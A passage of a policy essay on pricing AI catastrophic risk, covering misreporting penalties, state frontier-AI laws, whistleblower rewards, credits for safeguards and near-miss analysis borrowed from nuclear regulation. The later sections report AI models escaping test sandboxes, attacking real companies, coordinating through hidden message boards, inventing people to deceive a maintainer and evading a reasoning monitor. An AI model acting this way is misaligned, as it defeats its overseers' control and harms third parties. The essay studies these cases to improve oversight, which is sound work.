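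If a reported figure is a judgment and the regulator finds it too low, the regulator should replace it and charge the developer based on the new figure from then on. It should penalize the developer only if the developer did not believe the figure it reported, which internal documents might reveal.

A developer can save a great deal of money by withholding a single fact. Suppose it reports that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, but withholds a more reliable test in which they stopped 90%. Ten times as many dangerous requests get through as it claimed. If the risk is proportional to that number, a developer that paid $10 million should have paid $100 million. The regulator can calculate the evaded $90 million by putting the withheld result into the same risk model, without deciding whether the rest of the model is right.

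### What three states require

Three American states have laws against misreporting catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

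| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |

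The main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, although in Illinois this duty begins in 2028. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally.

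None of the laws requires a probability estimate. They define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through certain kinds of incident. New York and Illinois charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of running the law, so a safer company doesn't pay less.

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois's yearly audit covers compliance with that rule and with the published framework, and the Act restricts how a developer may pay its auditor. The auditor can see unredacted documents, so it could discover that a company had withheld a test result, but it doesn't have to decide whether the company's view of its risk is right. This arrangement is sensible for a charge, as long as somebody else decides how to use the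 facts the auditor finds.

An early draft of SB 53 would also have required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law does not require them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

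### A $90 million saving and a $1 million fine

Suppose California introduced a charge on AI risk without changing its fines, and the developer with the weak filters withheld its bad result. It saves $90 million. If the regulator audits every developer and detects one understatement in five, the developer can expect to pay

0.2 × ($90 million + $1 million) = $18.2 million.

A developer that misreports comes out $71.8 million ahead on average. Honest reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were about 99%, or if the fine were $360 million. If the law imposed the fine but did not make the developer repay the charge, the developer would keep $89 million even when an auditor caught it.

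Legislators considered larger fines. SB 53's maximum was $10 million before amendments, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million. Even a $30 million fine would raise the expected cost of withholding the result to only $24 million.

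A court might find several violations in one report, but penalties would reach $360 million only after 360 violations in California, or 121 in New York or Illinois. If the chance of detection is one in five, a single $1 million fine removes the expected profit from misreporting only when the developer stands to gain $250,000 or less.

The states wrote these fines to enforce publishing and reporting duties, and they may be adequate for that purpose because nobody currently saves $90 million by breaching those duties. A government that introduced a charge would need penalties that rise with the amount evaded, as tax penalties usually do.

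### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

Developers often discover mistakes after filing a report. Anthropic, for example, later raised its rating of the February risk from chemical and biological weapons. A company that faced a $360 million penalty for such a correction might prefer not to look for mistakes.

In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how to encourage confessions without encouraging offences. The state lets offenders who confess pay a fixed sum, equal to or slightly below what they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Breaking the law is then no more attractive than before, and the state doesn't have to spend money catching the people who confess.

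In the $90 million case with f at 4, a silent developer has a one in five chance of paying $450 million, which averages out to the $90 million it owed. The regulator could therefore charge a developer that comes forward only what it owed, with no penalty. If f were 6, silence would cost $126 million on average, so the regulator could charge $100 million and confessing would still be cheaper. The extra $10 million would discourage developers from filing careless reports and correcting them later.

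The discount should end when the audit begins, or when an employee reports the company. Otherwise, a developer could withhold a result and claim the discount only when an auditor was about to find it. If the developer could always tell when that was, it would pay $90 million in one case out of five and nothing in the others, an average of $18 million.

The state laws have no discount of this kind. They require companies to report critical safety incidents, and these reports can also help regulators check risk estimates, but the definition of an incident is narrow. All but one of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company that finds an old error in its test results would not usually have to report it as an incident.

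### Paying whistleblowers

Engineers know about the withheld tests they ran, which an auditor would have to find. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Both provisions cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and refer to older whistleblower laws for other employees. California removed contractors from its draft, although they do much of the AI model testing.

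A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier bill describes a June 2024 letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained about AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. Whistleblower protections don't give employees a financial reason to report those risks themselves. An employee who reports a developer may lose friends and a career, and any shares they own in the company may fall in value.

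The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At 10%, a $1 million fine would bring a reward of $100,000, which would hardly tempt someone with a well-paid job at an AI company, but the $450 million in the example would bring $45 million. If rewards raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, the AI regulator could lower f from 4 to 1. The developer would then owe $180 million, and the whistleblower would still get $18 million.

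Rewards also create some bad incentives. An employee might wait for the evaded amount to grow before reporting it, so the regulator should pay a smaller share for late reports. Someone might also report a colleague's honest opinion as fraud. Paying only for evidence of a concealed or false fact would prevent most such reports. Companies might respond to rewards by letting fewer employees see test results, which would harm their safety work.

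### Limits on penalties

A developer may lack the assets to pay a penalty for misreporting, just as it may lack the assets to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose the developer that saves $90 million by understating its risk has assets of $200 million. It could pay at most $200 million of a $450 million penalty, so with a one in five chance of detection, its expected penalty is only $40 million and it gains by misreporting. The chance of detection would have to be at least 45% to remove that gain.

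A government could make the executives who sign a risk report personally liable for false statements of fact, as American law does for company accounts. It could also suspend the company's right to sell the model, or base the company's charges for several years on a default value, the figure a regulator uses when a developer supplies no acceptable estimate. Neither suspension nor a default value would deter a company that was about to close anyway.

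The American constitution forbids excessive fines, and a court might well reject a penalty of 49 times the evaded charge. High multiples also make auditors' mistakes more expensive. If auditors wrongly accuse an honest developer of evading $90 million in 2% of audits, and demand $450 million each time, the developer's average yearly cost rises by $9 million. For a developer that owes $10 million, that nearly doubles the charge. Better detection lets the regulator use a lower multiple, which reduces both the cost of these mistakes and the problem of companies that cannot pay.

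The other limit is the exemption for honest error. All three state laws exempt a developer's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still lead to a fine. The exemption is appropriate for judgments, but when honest experts' estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a developer can defend almost any probability as reasonable.

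Applying the exemption to facts weakens deterrence, because the formula depends on the chance that the developer ends up paying. If auditors detect 40% of understatements but half of the developers they catch persuade a court that the error was honest, d is only 0.2, and f has to be 4 instead of 1.5. Under a charge, a developer with a good excuse should still repay what it owed, as a taxpayer does after an honest mistake. Repayment alone does not deter understatement, because a developer that only has to return the money if caught loses nothing by understating.

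A regulator can make it harder for developers to omit test results unnoticed by requiring them to file a list of planned tests before running them. A developer that lists ten tests and reports nine results then has to explain the missing result.

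## Reducing the charge for safeguards

Developers can also lower their risk honestly, by adding safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. Whether this saves them money depends on whether the government charges for *gross risk*, the estimated risk of a model before counting its safeguards, or *residual risk*, the estimated risk after counting them.

The same model can be sold with very different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone. Its filters block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, and an older model answers those requests instead (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A charge on gross risk would be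 the same for both products, while a charge on residual risk would take into account Fable's filters and the vetting of Mythos's customers.

Suppose a model has a gross risk of 1 in 1,000 a year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut that loss by 90%. Under a charge on gross risk, the developer owes $100 million a year with or without the safeguard, so it has no financial reason to install one. It can reduce the charge only by selling a less capable model. Under a charge on residual risk, installing the safeguard cuts the charge by $90 million a year.

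But the developer saves the same $90 million if the safeguard doesn't work but the regulator believes it does. A sensible charge therefore starts from the gross risk and lets developers earn reductions, or credits, by proving that their safeguards work. If the evidence is poor, the developer rather than the public then bears the uncertainty.

### Safeguards that fail together

When several safeguards stand between an attacker and a catastrophe,

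residual risk = gross risk × chance that every safeguard fails.

A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and run a monitor that alerts staff to suspicious customers. If each of these safeguards fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times, and the $100 million charge falls to $100,000.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, the chance that all of them fail is

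0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ = 0.0107,

or about 1 in 93. The charge should then be about $1.07 million, nearly 11 times as much. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard of the same kind would improve the figure only to 1 in 99. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would improve it to 1 in 171. A regulator that simply multiplied the failure rates would cut the charge by 90% for the fourth safeguard, which removes only 6% of the remaining risk.

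AI safeguards may well fail for the same reasons, because developers often build them from similar models. If a model doesn't recognise a dangerous request because it is in a rare language, a filter and a monitor trained on much the same text may miss it too. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches might also share that model's misaligned aims.

A shared cause of failure can be as simple as a wrong setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The error removed the isolation and left the model misinformed about whether its targets were real. The filters were off, as they usually are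 in such tests.

Anthropic's first search for such cases used an AI agent and missed the records containing the fourth. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a blind spot in Claude could affect both the behaviour and the review.

A regulator can test the safeguards together instead of guessing how many failures share a cause. If 1 in 93 attempts gets past all three, about five of 500 random attempts would succeed, and the chance that none would is less than 1 in 200. If the failures are independent, testers would expect at most one success. Real attackers, however, search for a method that defeats every safeguard, and once they find it they can reuse it and tell others. The relevant rate is therefore the share of determined attackers who eventually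 get through, which is higher than the share of individual requests that do.

Each safeguard also covers only some of the routes to harm. Of the $100 million, perhaps $60 million comes from customers who misuse the model, $30 million from thieves who might steal it, and $10 million from the model acting on its own inside the company. Filters that stop 99% of misuse reduce the total to $40.6 million, not to $1 million, because they leave the other two routes unchanged. Credits should therefore apply to individual routes in the risk model rather than to the total.

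The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected fairly modest benefits from safeguards. When they assumed practical precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 18 to five, but the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by less than half. These estimates cover the whole world, including careless companies, so one careful developer might deserve a larger credit. They are still a reason to doubt a claim that three safeguards remove 99.9% of the risk.

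### Evidence that could earn a credit

| Evidence | What it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by outside testers on the finished product | Credit for filters and for training the model to refuse | Criminals may find a method that the testers missed |
| Monitoring records | Proof that a safeguard was running, and how often it raised an alarm | A failure that the monitor didn't notice leaves no alarm |
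| Security reviews | Credit for protecting the model against theft | Few known thefts exist to test the reviewers' judgment |

Monitoring records matter even for a filter that has passed every test. Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for 11 months, and no test would have revealed this. Anthropic should have received no credit for filters on those conversations.

Outside testing can reveal problems that a company's own monitoring misses. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no cases of the model deliberately underperforming. But an external testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, and a regulator might agree but still give the company less credit for the sandbox.

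The regulator must also avoid counting a safeguard twice. If testers attack the finished product and 10% of attackers get through, that figure already reflects the product's filters. Giving the filters a separate 90% credit would wrongly lower the estimate to 1%.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

In November 2026 Anthropic published results on how its models behave in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec's article reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If a charge were proportional to this rate, the charge for Mythos 5.2 would be about one-thirteenth of the charge for Mythos 5.

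The test measures how often a model takes a tempting way out of its sandbox when there is one. Estimating risk also requires knowing how often real sandboxes have such flaws and how much damage a model does once outside. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% is therefore good evidence about behaviour in the test but weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

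Later that month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test of this kind in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something outside that would help. It has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may suggest urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside.

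The results depend on what the testers count. The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found there without reasonable grounds to think they were allowed to in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. A developer would prefer its credit to be based on the lower figures. A regulator worried about someone else hijacking a model after it gets out might prefer the higher ones.

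Anthropic isn't certain why the newer models did better. It thinks training them to respect boundaries may have helped, but this is hard to separate from other differences between the models. Siren provides clearer evidence about safeguards that Anthropic added to the same model. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside it fell by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on commands before they run, the rate of misuse was 0.1% for Mythos 5 and zero for the five other models.

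Regulators should ask for this kind of comparison because it changes only the safeguards and keeps the model and tasks the same. It also tests the safeguards together. But even if a model misused nothing in 1,700 independent scenarios, its true rate of misuse in similar scenarios could still be as high as 1 in 570. Anthropic also warns that the results don't show how likely misuse is in real use.

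### How insurers rate nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers, the group of insurance companies that covers the country's commercial reactors, already adjusts its prices for safety. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* explains that its engineers inspect sites partly to gather information for setting premiums. From these inspections the group works out an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that the rating correlates with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index that the industry's own inspectors usually keep private. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.)

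The correlation suggests that experienced inspectors can agree on which plants are better run, although the insurers' engineers stay in contact with the other two groups of inspectors, so the three sets of findings aren't fully independent. The correlation doesn't show that the surcharges are the right size. Like the German banks' models, the rating may be better at ranking risks than at measuring them.

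*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress that relies heavily on information from the insurers, describes how underwriters set a reactor's premium. The reactor's size and location usually affect it most. Underwriters also consider how well the building would contain a release of radiation, and they give credits or add charges after comparing the reactor's operating record with those of other reactors. They rely mainly on judgment, because there have been too few losses to set premiums statistically.

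In 2019 the average insurance premium for a site with one nuclear reactor was $987,000 for $450 million of cover, so even a 20% discount would have saved the operator less than $200,000 a year. The same discount on a $100 million AI charge would be worth $20 million, which would create a much stronger incentive to improve safety but also to mislead the inspector.

### Carbon credits that were mostly not real

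Carbon markets have given much larger credits, with poor results, and not only for California's forests. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. Less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

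| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Supplying efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power and improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

Outside auditors check such projects before they receive credits. But the rules often let project owners choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions, and some projects earned credits even though they would have gone ahead anyway. Factories can measure the gas they destroy, which may help explain the relatively good result for HFC-23. But they should be able to measure SF₆ too, and only 16% of those credits represented real emission cuts, so accurate measurement alone does not ensure that credits are real.

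If credits for AI safeguards were equally unreliable, a developer with a gross expected loss of $100 million might receive a $90 million credit for safeguards that reduced that loss by only $14.4 million. It would then pay a $10 million charge on a remaining expected loss of $85.6 million.

One of the main problems in carbon markets is judging whether a project would have happened without the credit. A wind farm that somebody would have built anyway should earn no credit, because the buyer uses the credit to justify extra emissions. This problem need not arise when a developer is charged for its own AI risk. Its filters reduce that risk even if it would have installed them anyway, so it should pay less. The problem would return if developers could earn credits by paying for safety work elsewhere, such as improvements to another company's security.

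### How much credit, and for how long

Since the evidence will probably exaggerate how well safeguards work, a regulator could give *partial credit*:

charge = gross charge × (1 − c × s).

Here s is the share of the risk that the safeguards appear to remove, and c is the fraction of it that the regulator credits. With s at 90% and c at 80%, the developer in the example owes $28 million instead of the $10 million it would owe with full credit. Unlike the floor under banks' estimates, this formula lowers the charge for every improvement, by $800,000 for each further $1 million of measured risk reduction. However, a developer with perfect safeguards would still owe $20 million. The regulator could raise c as the evidence improves, for example from 50% for a company's own tests to 80% for outside tests, and to 95% once records show that the safeguards have run without interruption for two years.

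Credits should expire, because attackers find new methods and developers change their products. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, since a better filter stops fewer harmless requests, but tests of the old filters can't confirm it. A credit might last six months or until the developer makes a significant change, whichever comes first.

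A regulator should also *withdraw credit after a failure*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* mentions OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After such an escape, the developer should lose any credit it received for the environment until outside testers confirm the repair, and so should any other developer that relies on the same software.

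The developer should also repay any credit it received while a safeguard wasn't working. If the developer reports the failure itself, the regulator could choose not to add a penalty, as with other self-reported errors.

Most credits should end when a developer *releases the weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Filters and monitors run on the developer's own computers, and people who download the weights can run the model without them. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable as the same model as Mythos with filters added, so anyone with the weights could run it without the filters. People with the weights can often also undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. The charge for the developer in the example would rise from $10 million to nearly $100 million a year. A few measures might keep some credit, such as leaving dangerous biology research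 out of the training data, at least until somebody trains the model on that research. The part of the estimate that covers theft should never include credit for filters, because a thief who has the weights can also run the model without them.

### Practices, results and lists of approved measures

A regulator can give credit for practices, such as running a filter or requiring two people to approve access to the weights, or for results, such as how many attackers get through. Practices are easier to check, but a developer can run a filter that hardly works. A credit based on the number of blocked requests would have fallen by more than half between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, even if both were equally safe. Results are the better basis where testers can measure them, as they can for filters. Nobody can realistically test protection against theft by a foreign intelligence service often enough, so the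 regulator would have to rely mostly on practices for that.

Rewarding the absence of accidents doesn't work for rare catastrophes. American Nuclear Insurers refunds up to 75% of premiums, depending on the whole industry's claims, which gives operators some reason to care about safety at one another's plants. But under a similar scheme, AI developers would almost always collect their refunds, regardless of their safeguards.

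A fixed list of credited measures is the simplest system to run, and cyber insurers set similar conditions for cover. One objection is that it discourages developers from using better safeguards that are not on the list. Suppose a developer faces a gross charge of $100 million a year, equal to its expected loss, and can choose between two safeguards that each cost $5 million. The listed one earns a 50% credit but removes only 30% of the risk, while a new, unlisted one removes 80% and earns no credit. The developer installs the listed one because it reduces the charge by $50 million, and the expected loss is $70 million a year instead of $20 million. Trout notes a similar complaint that some insurers encourage customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes.

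The regulator could let developers apply for credit for unlisted measures if they pay for outside tests comparing the model with and without those measures. Small companies could still use the list and avoid the cost of testing. The regulator would need to review the list often, since companies that sell a listed product will lobby to keep it there.

A list of approved safeguards can also make them fail together across the industry. If every developer installs the same approved filter, an attack that defeats it will work on all their models. Each developer might get excellent results in its own tests until then, so the regulator should give less credit for a filter that most of the industry already uses.

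## Checking estimates against near misses

Tests can check how well a filter or a sandbox works, but waiting for catastrophes is too slow a way to check the whole estimate. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of getting through n years without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 3. After n quiet years, a statistician can therefore be 95% confident only that the yearly rate is below

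3/n.

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out annual rates above 3 in 10. Ruling out an annual rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or 1,500 years if twenty equally risky models were in use at once.

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes. A *precursor* is a real event that completed some of the steps leading to a catastrophe. If a model breaks out of its sandbox and somebody stops it, an analyst can estimate the chance that nobody would have stopped it and a catastrophe would have followed. Ten events with a 1 in 1,000 chance each add up to 0.01 expected catastrophes, which can be compared with the developer's estimate. American nuclear regulators have used this method since 1979.

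### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program shortly after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A review committee had already urged it in 1978 to learn more from reactors' operating records. The program looks for events that could have led to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure:

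1. Plant operators report certain failures and emergency shutdowns. A national laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85% of them.
2. For the rest, analysts estimate the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If a rough calculation can't rule out a significant risk, they take a computer model of the plant's risks, change it to show what had failed, and run it again. They also consider whether the staff could have repaired the fault in time.
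3. They classify the event by that chance. Other analysts check the work, and the operator has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.
4. They add up the results for all plants to follow the industry's total risk from year to year.

The second step depends on what happened. If a plant lost its outside power supply, analysts take that as given and calculate the chance that core damage would follow. If equipment was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken generator raises a plant's risk from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 a year for three months. The fault adds 4 in 100,000 a year for a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000. When two faults overlap, analysts examine the overlap separately, because two broken safety systems can add much more risk together than the sum of what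 each would add alone.

| Chance of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through most of the steel in one part of the reactor vessel's lid. If the lid had burst, debris might have clogged the emergency cooling system, and its pumps might have failed. Nobody was hurt and the fuel stayed intact, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. The government's main study had estimated the chance of core damage for American reactors at 1 in 20,000 a year. At that rate, a plant would take 120 years to accumulate as much risk.

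Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening left 24, of which nine were precursors. The NRC also counted a tenth precursor without an operator's report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. Two account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so one mistake in analysing a serious event can affect that total more than dozens of minor events do.

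### How experience tested the early reactor estimates

The 1 in 20,000 figure comes from the 1975 Rasmussen report, which used risk models like those now proposed for AI. Trout compares it with a 1981 study of the premiums insurers charged nuclear plants. The premiums implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), 50 times the Rasmussen rate. Premiums also cover insurers' expenses and profit, so the insurers may have thought the risk was somewhat lower.

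American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. If the Rasmussen figure had been right, the chance of an accident by then would have been about 2%. But one accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 70 per reactor-year, so the accident alone couldn't show how wrong the report was.

The precursor program's first major report, dated June 1982 in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), covered 1969 to 1979. It put the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The insurers' figure falls inside that range. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents also found the insurers' estimate more accurate than the Rasmussen report's.

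A charge calculated from the Rasmussen report would therefore have been far too low, even though its analysts had much better information about reactors than anyone has about AI. The insurers had almost no accidents to learn from either, but they had their own money at stake. The NRC now also uses precursors to correct its risk models, for example where one cause can disable several safety systems.

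### The near misses of 2026

Several AI incidents in 2026 would qualify as precursors to a loss of control. All of them happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off.

| Incident | How far the models got | What stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Broke into another company's servers and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | The two companies' security teams |
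| Four incidents at Anthropic | Entered real companies' systems | One model stopped when it realised that its target was real; Anthropic found the incidents later in its records |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Tried to add malicious code to a public software project | The project's maintainer refused the code |

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21 and later called it a "warning shot". On July 20, it had described another model that escaped a sandbox and posted on the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

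The breach had precursors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, starting in May, AI agents in separate training runs left messages for one another on an internal server and found a way onto the internet. One team noticed this in late May. When the server failed in early July, the people who handled the failure didn't know what the messages meant. They rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had set up a new message board and started attacking other companies. If OpenAI had been required to report such events, outside analysts might have examined the May incident before the July one.

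In the most serious of the four incidents that Anthropic (2026) investigated, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It then used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

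AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers runs of the same test by seven models. Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models never did in 44 runs between them, though by the 3/n rule their true rate could still be as high as 7%. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept its code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

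These figures can't simply be turned into a yearly rate. Anthropic first found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. After it widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it had found a total of four, or one in 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because most of the added transcripts came from work in which such an incident was much less likely. It makes more sense to count near misses per model-year (one model in use for one year), as the NRC counts per reactor-year.

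AI analysts have one advantage over nuclear engineers, because they can repeat part of a near miss. Anthropic restarted its models from various points in the recorded incidents. The model that had stopped by itself usually continued its attack in these repeats, so it may have stopped by luck. Anthropic also found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the victims as simulated. An analyst could use results like these to estimate how often the next step would have succeeded, instead of asking experts to guess.

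### From near misses to a yearly rate

In a hypothetical example, a developer declares that each of its models has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, so it pays $1 million a year per model. It has used ten models for five years, or 50 model-years, and analysts have recorded twelve precursors in that time.

| Precursors | Chance that each would have led to catastrophe | Total |
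|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| **12** | | **0.012** |

The yearly rate is 0.012 ÷ 50 = 0.00024, or 2.4 in 10,000. That is 24 times the declared figure, and the charge for each model should be $24 million.

The regulator can also check whether the developer was merely unlucky. If the declared rate of one catastrophe per 100,000 model-years is right, events with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe can't happen more than once per 1,000 model-years on average, because they alone would then cause more catastrophes than the developer declared. The chance of at least one such event in 50 model-years is therefore at most 5%. A single serious near miss in that time is good evidence against the declared rate, provided that the 1 in 100 is about right.

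### Where the calculation can go wrong

The 1 in 100 also comes from a risk model. If the right figure for that event is 1 in 1,000, the total falls to 0.003 and the rate is six times the declared one. If it is 1 in 10, the rate is 204 times the declared one. Precursors are a good check on how often models complete the early steps, such as leaving a sandbox. They provide little evidence about later steps that no model has completed, and the experts who disagreed about the original estimate would probably disagree about those steps too.

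Analysts must also decide what counts as one event. AISI recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5, but most belonged to one long series by a single agent. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, counting all 17 separately would give a total 17 times higher than counting them all as one event with that same chance. The NRC has a rule for one version of this problem. When a reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, analysts calculate the risks from the shutdown and the fault separately and keep only the higher figure.

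Reactor operators discover many faults during tests, and the NRC counts them. One of its 2024 precursors was a backup generator that failed during a 24-hour test at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. An AI analyst should include test incidents too, even though charging for something a model did with its filters off might seem unfair. AISI points out that the public can't buy the models in the form it tested, so the analyst should lower the chance of catastrophe where a filter would normally have been on. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers to report certain serious incidents only if they happen outside structured testing. It would not require them to report any of the incidents in the table above.

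How dangerous a test incident was depends partly on why the model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments, in which it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the victims were real. The model acknowledged that it might do harm but continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator that had scored the incident in July would have had to raise the score in September.

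AI models also change faster than reactors. In a simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took such actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Test conditions change as well. By October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access and started monitoring tests as they ran, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A regulator should therefore give recent near misses more weight, though this leaves fewer to count.

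The number of near misses also depends on the tasks that models are given. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. A developer that stopped giving its models impossible problems would probably have fewer near misses. It would deserve a lower charge only if its customers also rarely gave them impossible problems.

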